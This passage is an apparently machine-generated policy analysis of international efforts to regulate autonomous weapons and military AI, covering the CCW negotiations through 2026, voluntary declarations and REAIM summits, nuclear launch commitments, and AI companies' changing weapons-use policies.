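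#### Banning some systems and restricting others

In the early 2020s many governments, including France and Germany, came to favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of the rest. They could agree on this structure while disagreeing about which weapons to ban. Banning only weapons that can't comply with the law of war would prohibit what is already illegal, while also banning weapons that operate without human control would create a new prohibition.

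In 2023 the members told the GGE to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. At a consultation recorded in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he called the text a "best guess".

The November 2024 version referred to "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and would have banned systems that lacked it. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group, thought these rules had the two-tier structure it wanted. Many states preferred the phrase "meaningful human control". Australia said this was vague and open to differing interpretations, according to a United Nations transcript, and accepted the other wording as a "pragmatic compromise". "Context-appropriate" is hardly more precise,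 and it makes it easier for a government to argue that a given weapon needs very little control.

#### What the chair's text lost and kept

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December 2025, no longer included the ban on systems without human control. Under the text, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and states "should" ensure it. The remaining bans covered weapons that can't be used lawfully and attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

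*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair had also moved the control phrase out of the section on existing law. Its placement there had suggested that the law of war already requires human control. After the move, a government could more easily treat control as good practice rather than a legal requirement.

The description of the weapons had also narrowed. The version that Article 36 reviewed covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The December version replaced "and/or" with a list of all three tasks, so it might not cover a weapon that attacks by itself after a person has identified the target. But the December text specified that a weapon still counts when a person sets its target parameters in advance. So a drone set to hunt for radars would be covered, even though an operator had chosen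 radars as the target.

The practical measures were the strongest part of the text. Under them, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. They should also make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it can't significantly change its own mission unless a person intervenes. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, has no general limit on the number of attacks.

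Campaigners got one deleted requirement restored. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the chair had removed a requirement for the effects of these weapons to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and asked for the ban on systems without human control. The chair's July draft report restored the requirement in a slightly different form, but not the ban.

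The same draft dropped another safeguard, which restricted targets to those that are military "by nature". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, wanted this restriction restored. A tank is military by nature, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops, and they may get off before a drone launched at the bus arrives. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations.

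### The final week of drafting

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" to win over states that disliked the original wording. An automatic transcript records much of the argument that followed (United Nations, 2026).

"Human" describes both nouns in the old word order but only "judgment" in the new one. Pakistan objected that readers might think a machine could control itself. Norway said the phrase in the draft was already a major concession and feared that machines would take over more of the human role. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the chair to attach "human" to both nouns.

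Britain, Israel and Japan supported the change. Israel argued that the old phrase could imply human control throughout an operation, although people may exercise their judgment earlier, when designing the weapon or planning the mission. Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. This is true of a weapon with a built-in geographical limit, which still applies after the crew has stopped watching. But Pakistan pointed out that people chose that limit.

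In the chair's new phrase, "human" went with "judgment", the word the United States prefers, and the campaigners' word lost it.

#### A decision at launch or a power to intervene

The next sentence in the chair's proposal mattered more than the order of the nouns, because it would let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law of war.

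A commander might decide, when launching a swarm of drones, that an attack on a tank formation is lawful. Twenty minutes later, with the drones still on their way, the tanks could have scattered and be hiding among houses. Pakistan warned that under the chair's sentence, the decision at launch could satisfy the whole requirement, regardless of what the commander could do afterwards. Ireland proposed that people must also keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Norway wanted to add that this includes reassessing an attack when circumstances change.

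Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds and a person has no time to intervene. Norway answered that its wording didn't demand constant control, only that somebody be able to act on a new judgment when the law requires one. Norway's argument was stronger, because an air-defence crew that has no time for a second judgment isn't required to make one, whereas the commander of the swarm has twenty minutes. But "throughout the operation" does sound like constant supervision, so Singapore had reason to want clearer wording.

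The delegations also disagreed about whether the list of practical measures was compulsory. Israel wanted the text to say that control "can include, where appropriate," such measures, and Canada didn't regard them as cumulative obligations. Egypt and the ICRC said that states must take all of them. The chair's version stated neither position, and Norway called it "quite clever". The chair had also removed the limit on the number of attacks as redundant. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC, among others, asked the chair to restore it.

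American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete or weaken widely supported passages that week. A person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that "it was death by a thousand paper cuts," a remark Løvold quotes.

#### What the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The inverted phrase appears to have survived, since Türkiye's closing statement, in another United Nations transcript, refers to "control and human judgment" throughout the text. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant human control. The report has therefore been open to reinterpretation since its adoption, because a government that wants a narrow reading can cite Türkiye's statement.

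No delegation blocked the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon, although governments had long failed to agree on a definition. Paragraph 25 describes it as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the law scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but doubts the chair's assurance that the two phrases mean the same thing.

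Suppose a surveillance drone spots a vehicle, a program at headquarters confirms that it is a launcher, and a missile battery fires, all without a human operator. Because the battery can also fire without the drone, the drone might not count as part of the weapon under the old wording, but it probably does under the new wording. Governments might then have to review the legality of sensors and software that they have never treated as weapons. The new wording widened the text's scope in the same week that its language on human control became narrower, though Sari isn't sure the drafters intended this.

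### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with it. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. His plan allowed more negotiating time in total and kept the key terms "negotiate" and "protocol".

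Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates continued informally. It argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing NPR and Politico, recounts that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France and Germany had backed the two-tier approach a few years earlier, but France now suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

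The mandate shrank in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed as new versions appeared on the screen:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" stood in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
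3. On Friday afternoon the text offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. During the night this became a protocol again, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
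6. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 a.m. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking rules had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

#### What "elaborate" commits anyone to

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) will meet again in 2027 and report back in 2028. According to Jurist, states will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group has finished drafting it.

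In practice, the members' only obligation to one another is to spend two years drafting and produce a report. They don't have to agree to a treaty, ban any weapon or limit their deployment of weapons during the talks. A state that dislikes the draft can block it, or let it through and still refuse to make it binding.

The verb in the CCW mandate is less of a problem than campaigners suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's refers only to an "instrument", which could be a set of guidelines.

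The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one, because the group now has to write an instrument rather than formulate elements of one. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also saw a significant achievement but told the Associated Press that the glass was "half full or half empty", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

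### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily every year since 2023. These are the tallies in its First Committee, where all UN members first vote on disarmament resolutions:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report from the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
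| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Support has stayed flat while the requests have become more demanding, so the governments voting yes have moved further than the totals suggest.

The United States made the most important switch, voting yes in 2023 and 2024 and then, after a change of president, no in 2025 and 2026. The only other countries to vote no on 29 October 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, the last two of which had abstained in 2023. India had voted no in 2023 but no longer did by 2026.

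Support for a binding treaty is weaker than these majorities suggest. Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey didn't vote against the 2026 resolution, yet three weeks later the EU diplomats named all four among the states resisting binding rules in Geneva. The two positions are compatible because the resolution calls for "an instrument" without specifying a treaty. A count by the coalition Stop Killer Robots may be a better measure. Midway through the Review Conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is still a large majority of the CCW's members, if nearly all of the 98 belong to it.

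### Cover for deployment or groundwork for a treaty

Campaigners argue that governments have been able to point to the talks while they built the weapons. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank that campaigns for a treaty, complained in a statement quoted by ABC News that states had settled for a 14th year of talk "while these weapons enable atrocities". Türkiye's closing statement in September supports part of this argument. Türkiye insisted that discussions are most productive in the CCW, by consensus, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. A government that holds both positions can use the talks to keep the subject out of any forum that might produce a treaty.

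It is harder to show that the talks led to more weapons. Russia and Ukraine are at war and would probably have built autonomous drones anyway. The talks may have delayed a treaty among other states by giving those that wanted one a reason to wait. The seven proposers and their allies spent three years on the latest round, and many of them would otherwise have been free to start negotiating a treaty elsewhere.

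Supporters reply that the talks produced language that a later treaty can build on. Sierra Leone told the group that whatever text the group preserved would shape the starting point for negotiations, according to a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the chair's text. The agreed description of the weapons is probably the most valuable result, because disputes over definitions can take up years of a treaty negotiation. Diplomats also now know where they disagree, including on whether a commander must be able to act on a second judgment after launch.

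The adopted text is, however, a poor foundation for rules on human control. The ban on systems without such control disappeared before the final year, and the remaining phrase does not specify who or what exercises control. The states that wanted stronger wording gave it up to get consensus, and the United States and Russia then refused to open negotiations based on even the weaker wording. If the next group starts from the September report, it will carry those concessions into talks where the states that made them can ask for more.

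### Leaving for a forum that votes

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, had already called for Norway and others to prepare a parallel process. The models for such a process are the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Governments that wanted these bans wrote them outside the CCW, without the consent of those that didn't.

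To negotiate without the consensus rule, the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or a group of willing states could call its own conference. Either way, Russia could no longer get a word removed by refusing to accept it.

The usual objection to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that the main military powers would stay out. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions convention, and they make or use many of the weapons that a new treaty would need to cover. A treaty without them would bind mostly governments that don't have such weapons. Countries that fear a Russian attack might also refuse to give up a weapon that Russia keeps. The CCW has been more successful at bringing in the United States, which has joined all five existing protocols.

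The objection is weaker than it appears, because a CCW protocol wouldn't bind those powers either unless they chose to join. The consensus rule lets them control the wording without obliging them to accept the result. The members who want a treaty accept this in the hope that Washington and Moscow will sign a text written to suit them. So far both have opposed even a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stronger rules among 98 states could still affect states outside the agreement, since weapons makers want to export to the 98 and allied armies plan operations together.

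States don't have to choose between the two routes yet, because they can attend the GGE in 2027 and 2028 while drafting a treaty elsewhere. They could base that treaty on the chair's July draft instead of the September report, and add the ban from 2024. The July draft kept the word "human" before both "judgement" and "control".

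## Voluntary declarations between states, and human control of nuclear launch

A voluntary declaration applies only to the governments that endorse it, so no government can veto it. Its drafters still have a reason to weaken it, because they want endorsements. The United States launched such a declaration on military AI in 2023, and a series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea has produced three more texts. None of the four is legally binding. Most promises that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons are also voluntary, but they have lasted better than the other commitments.

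### Two versions of the Political Declaration

The US State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces its twelve guidelines. Eight months later, the United States had not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a law journal article. A second version, with ten measures, followed in November. Steene and Jenks (2023) print this version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop it.

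| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in critical actions | No mention | Looser |
| Human judgment | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" | Looser |
| Switching systems off | Build systems so that they can be deactivated | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard | Looser |
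| Legal compliance | "Effective steps" to ensure only lawful use | "Appropriate steps" to ensure lawful use | Slightly looser |
| Senior oversight | Of "all" high-consequence AI | "Effectively and appropriately", but without "all" | Mixed |
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement some | Adopt and implement "these principles" | Mixed |
| Audits | Auditable methods and data | Also transparent, but only to a state's own defence staff | Mixed |
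| Training | Understand what the AI can and can't do | Also reduce the risk of automation bias | Tighter |
| Protecting civilians | No separate measure | Consider using AI to improve it | Slightly tighter |
| Unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" | None |
| Defined uses; testing | Required | Required, in nearly the same words | None |
| Exports | Discuss how the guidelines apply to them | No mention | Looser |

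The February nuclear clause called for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions on nuclear use. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), many of the endorsing states were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise the weapons. So the clause was dropped because of governments that wanted more restraint. The United States, which had drafted it, already followed the same policy.

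The loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to explain, because the phrase is the Pentagon's own standard. Depp considers every change except the nuclear one an improvement or very minor, and doesn't discuss this one. Steene and Jenks don't explain it in their commentary either. Perhaps some governments didn't want to endorse the American formula while arguing for human control in the CCW talks. Austria, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, agreed to chair one of the declaration's working groups.

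Part of the idea survives in the preamble, which still refers to "a responsible human chain of command and control", and in the measure that states should train people to make "context-informed judgments". But a duty to train people is weaker than a duty to make sure they use their judgment. If an officer completes the training and then approves a list of targets without reading it, the state has still met the training measure. Under the February text, the state would also have had to ensure an appropriate level of human judgment.

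The change to the off switch also matters. Steene and Jenks argue that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible consequences of a failure, and the declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons. That is a good reason for flexibility in general, but the drafters could have kept the firm rule for weapons.

#### What the endorsements cost

The November version had 32 endorsing states on the day Vice President Kamala Harris announced it, 47 about three weeks later (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and 54 by March 2024 (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). The United States gained support after weakening the text, and Depp's account suggests that the change to the nuclear clause helped. Nobody has shown that the change to the wording on human judgment also helped. Some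 of the growth probably came from nine months of diplomacy rather than from changes to the text.

Giving up the nuclear clause was also a small concession, since most of the 54 states have no nuclear weapons and the United States and the United Kingdom had made the same commitment in 2022. Giving up the human judgment standard was a larger concession because every army that uses AI could have applied it.

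Despite its endorsements, the declaration's process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

### Three summits on military AI

The summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, are open to companies and researchers as well as governments. Each has ended with a text that governments could endorse.

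| Summit | Main words on the human role | Nuclear clause | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | No | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Yes | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | AI should "support, not replace" human judgement | No | 45 | No | No |

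REAIM (2023), issued in The Hague, asked for human responsibility and oversight but not human control. It acknowledged that people have limited time and capacity to oversee AI, which is the main problem when software produces targets faster than officers can check them.

In Seoul, REAIM (2024) went further by including control over the use of force. The full phrase was weaker than the table suggests, because it called for "appropriate measures that relate to" judgement and control, and a measure can relate to control without providing it. The Seoul text also restored, almost word for word, the nuclear clause that the Political Declaration had dropped, and added that the clause was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That answered the objection that the clause legitimised the weapons, and 61 states supported the text, according to South Korea's Foreign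 Ministry. The United States might have saved its own clause in 2023 with a similar line.

China had endorsed the Hague text but did not endorse the Seoul text, mainly because of its nuclear clause, as Just Security reports.

In A Coruña, REAIM dropped the nuclear clause and the phrase about control over the use of force. Its sentence on human judgement covers only decision-support software. That is useful because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons largely doesn't cover such software. The sentence also lists fatigue and training among the factors that should determine how much people are involved. Elsewhere, the text recommends audit trails and incident reports.

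The A Coruña text's weaker wording did not attract wider support. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it on the day, and the United States and China, both nuclear-armed, did not. An undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, still 16 fewer than in Seoul.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones with them.

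The American refusal was part of a broader change of policy. The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in November 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 accepted "any lawful use" of AI as the limit. Because Washington had rejected the whole approach, softer wording in A Coruña would probably not have won its support.

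It isn't clear why the nuclear clause was dropped again. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, suggests that nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed both the Seoul text with the clause and the A Coruña text without it. The drafters may have hoped to win back China's support.

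### What nuclear-armed states have promised

In January 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised "human political control" of its own weapons in June 2022. That August it joined the United States and France in a working paper containing the wording that the State Department later used in its declaration.

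By July 2026 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had made some statement of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China joined in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In 2026 India promised that decisions about nuclear weapons would stay under human control, and Russia reported that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Pakistan has backed the principle and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

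These promises cover different parts of a nuclear strike. Radars and satellites first detect an attack, and officers tell a leader what the data mean. The leader then decides whether to strike, usually choosing from plans that staff prepared in advance, and crews carry out the order.

| Commitment | Early warning and advice | Choice of targets | Decision to strike | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
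| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Critical actions | Not mentioned | Yes | Critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US defence policy act for 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Assumes the president decides | "Positive human actions" |
| US report to the nuclear treaty conference, 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI banned | Not mentioned |

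The 2022 wording is the broadest of the early promises, because "informing" a decision seems to include early warning. Its reach depends on which actions a government considers critical. The Biden and Xi statement covers much less. China accepted that statement two months after rejecting the Seoul text, so it may have been willing to promise human control of the decision but not of everything that leads up to it.

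The US act's clause on human action states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle, but it names no penalty. The Senate committee's draft ban on AI launch decisions revives an idea that members of both parties proposed in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft does not ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting. For example, if a president chose one of five attack plans after software had picked all 200 targets in it, the ban would not apply because a person made the decision.

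#### Changes under President Trump

The Trump administration kept the promise. In its report to the May 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The 2022 American version required a human for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Although it sounds firmer, the new wording might allow a chain of automated steps with one person at the end, whereas the old wording required a person at each critical step. But the administration presented the policy as unchanged, so the difference in wording may not be meaningful.

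A binding U.S. government rule on human control of nuclear launch has probably lapsed. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the rule, a White House prohibition on using AI to remove the human in the loop, from the framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. President Trump repealed the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, though the new classified annex may contain a replacement.

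After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves a strike after a glance is still involved in it. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At about the same time, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

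### Why the nuclear promise has lasted

No government is known to have withdrawn its promise to keep nuclear launch under human control, and more have made one since 2022. Meanwhile, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the NPT conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states might cooperate more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions.

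The promise to keep nuclear launch under human control is narrow enough that a government can honor it while building more warheads, new missiles and autonomous drones. States also do not have to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, because it is clear what it means for a president to order a nuclear strike.

Promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launch also sacrifices little military advantage. A missile-defence crew that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose the battle, but a president whose submarines can survive a first strike loses much less by waiting, since they can still retaliate the next day. The promise also protects the power of the leaders who make it. Limits on conventional weapons take options away from commanders, while this promise prevents a machine from taking over the most important decision a leader has, whether to start a nuclear war.

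Few governments want a system that can launch nuclear weapons without a human order. A state might want one if it fears that an enemy could kill its leaders before they order retaliation. Depp wrote in 2024 that Russia "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control". Russia's 2026 statement does not rule out such a system, because human judgment can play a decisive role when officers design and activate it, long before it fires.

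These reasons make the promise look less like self-restraint. Most governments have given up something they did not want, so we don't know whether they would keep the promise if doing so put them at a disadvantage.

### Nobody can check

Satellite images can't show which software runs in a command bunker, though they can be used to count missile silos. States keep their nuclear command systems secret and isolated, and an inspector who saw one could not know whether someone updated it afterward. Even the presence of a human operator is little proof of human judgment if that person has orders to confirm whatever the system recommends.

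Secrecy is less of a problem if states have little reason to cheat. An automatic launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that built one for deterrence would want to reveal it. This doesn't apply to a state that wants guaranteed revenge, or to one that automates one step after another to save time without ever deciding to remove people. The second case seems more likely, and in that case a government might not notice that it had broken its promise.

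States could at least agree on what the promise means. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on putting the promise into practice. Two months later, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They could use the dialogue to discuss nuclear systems, although the announcement doesn't mention them.

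### When software shapes the warning

A leader could keep full control of the decision and still depend on a machine for nearly everything they know about the attack. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* warns that developers have little real data on which to train a system that recognises nuclear attacks, and that an enemy might corrupt the data they do have. It also warns that faster analysis can shorten the time for deliberation, and that people under pressure may trust a recommendation because it looks objective.

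False alarms are a particular problem because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1 per cent, because false alarms are about a hundred times more common than attacks. A leader who hears that the system is "99 per cent accurate" could easily conclude that the attack is almost certainly real. Other evidence, such as a political crisis or a second sensor, would change the odds, which is why people need time to look for it.

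In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although seven of them support human control in some form. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

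Their stated reasons varied. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan thought the text missed some risks. The United States, Britain and France objected that it left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems, which suggests they want to keep the option of using it.

Software that compares several sensors might recognise a false alarm sooner than a tired analyst and give a leader more time. A government could get this benefit and still have analysts read one stream of radar and satellite data without AI, so that a person could contradict the software before the leader decides. The 2022 promise about "informing" decisions comes closest to requiring such a check, while the statement by Biden and Xi doesn't mention it.

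## Company bans on weapons work and the terms of government contracts

An AI company can change its published policy without anyone else's approval, so its ban on weapons work is easier to drop than a directive or a treaty. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and deleted the promise in 2025. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024 and in 2026 agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. In negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use but kept two, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

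For government customers, the contract often matters more than the company's policy, because the company can give one customer terms it refuses everyone else.

### Google deletes its pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme to search drone footage. After staff protests, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. They listed four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

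The pledge did not rule out military work. Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google could also have argued that Maven itself complied. The "principal purpose" of a program that labels vehicles in drone footage is labelling, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the military does with the labels.

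On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list and shortened the rest.

| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not pursue them | No mention | Looser |
| Surveillance | None that violates "internationally accepted norms" | No mention | Looser |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" them | Looser |
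| Human role | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" | Looser |
| Benefits and risks | Likely benefits must substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Nearly the same | None |

In a blog post explaining the deletion, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI, which they argued democracies should lead, and AI's development into a general-purpose technology. The second reason is partly persuasive. Google could state the principal purpose of an image classifier in 2018, but the same language model can write emails and sort targets. That is a reason to rewrite the pledge to cover uses, though, not to delete it. Competition is a weaker reason, because critics told Google in 2018 that its refusal would help China, and Google made the pledge anyway. If the drafters had already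 heard that argument and rejected it, the deletion weakened Google's commitment rather than correcting a mistake.

Google's defence work had grown even before the deletion. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside three other companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, and in December it launched GenAI.mil, its internal generative AI platform, with Google's Gemini as the first model. The 2018 pledge might have allowed all of this. But Google's current principles don't specifically rule out an officer using Gemini to draft a list of targets.

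### OpenAI narrows its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the version published that day, OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" but still told users not to "develop or use weapons". The company said some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to secure widely used software.

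The change was partly a correction. The old rule's stated aim was to prevent physical harm, but it banned everything military, including an army hospital's appointment letters. The new rule was harder to apply, though, because it is easier to tell whether a customer is an army than whether a model that summarises intelligence for an air strike is being used as part of a weapon. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to help the arms company Anduril improve its defences against drones.

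### Anthropic keeps two limits

Anthropic, too, gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. The best account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

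Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, since it granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic weakened its promise by agreeing to drop most of the restrictions, but it refused to drop the last two.

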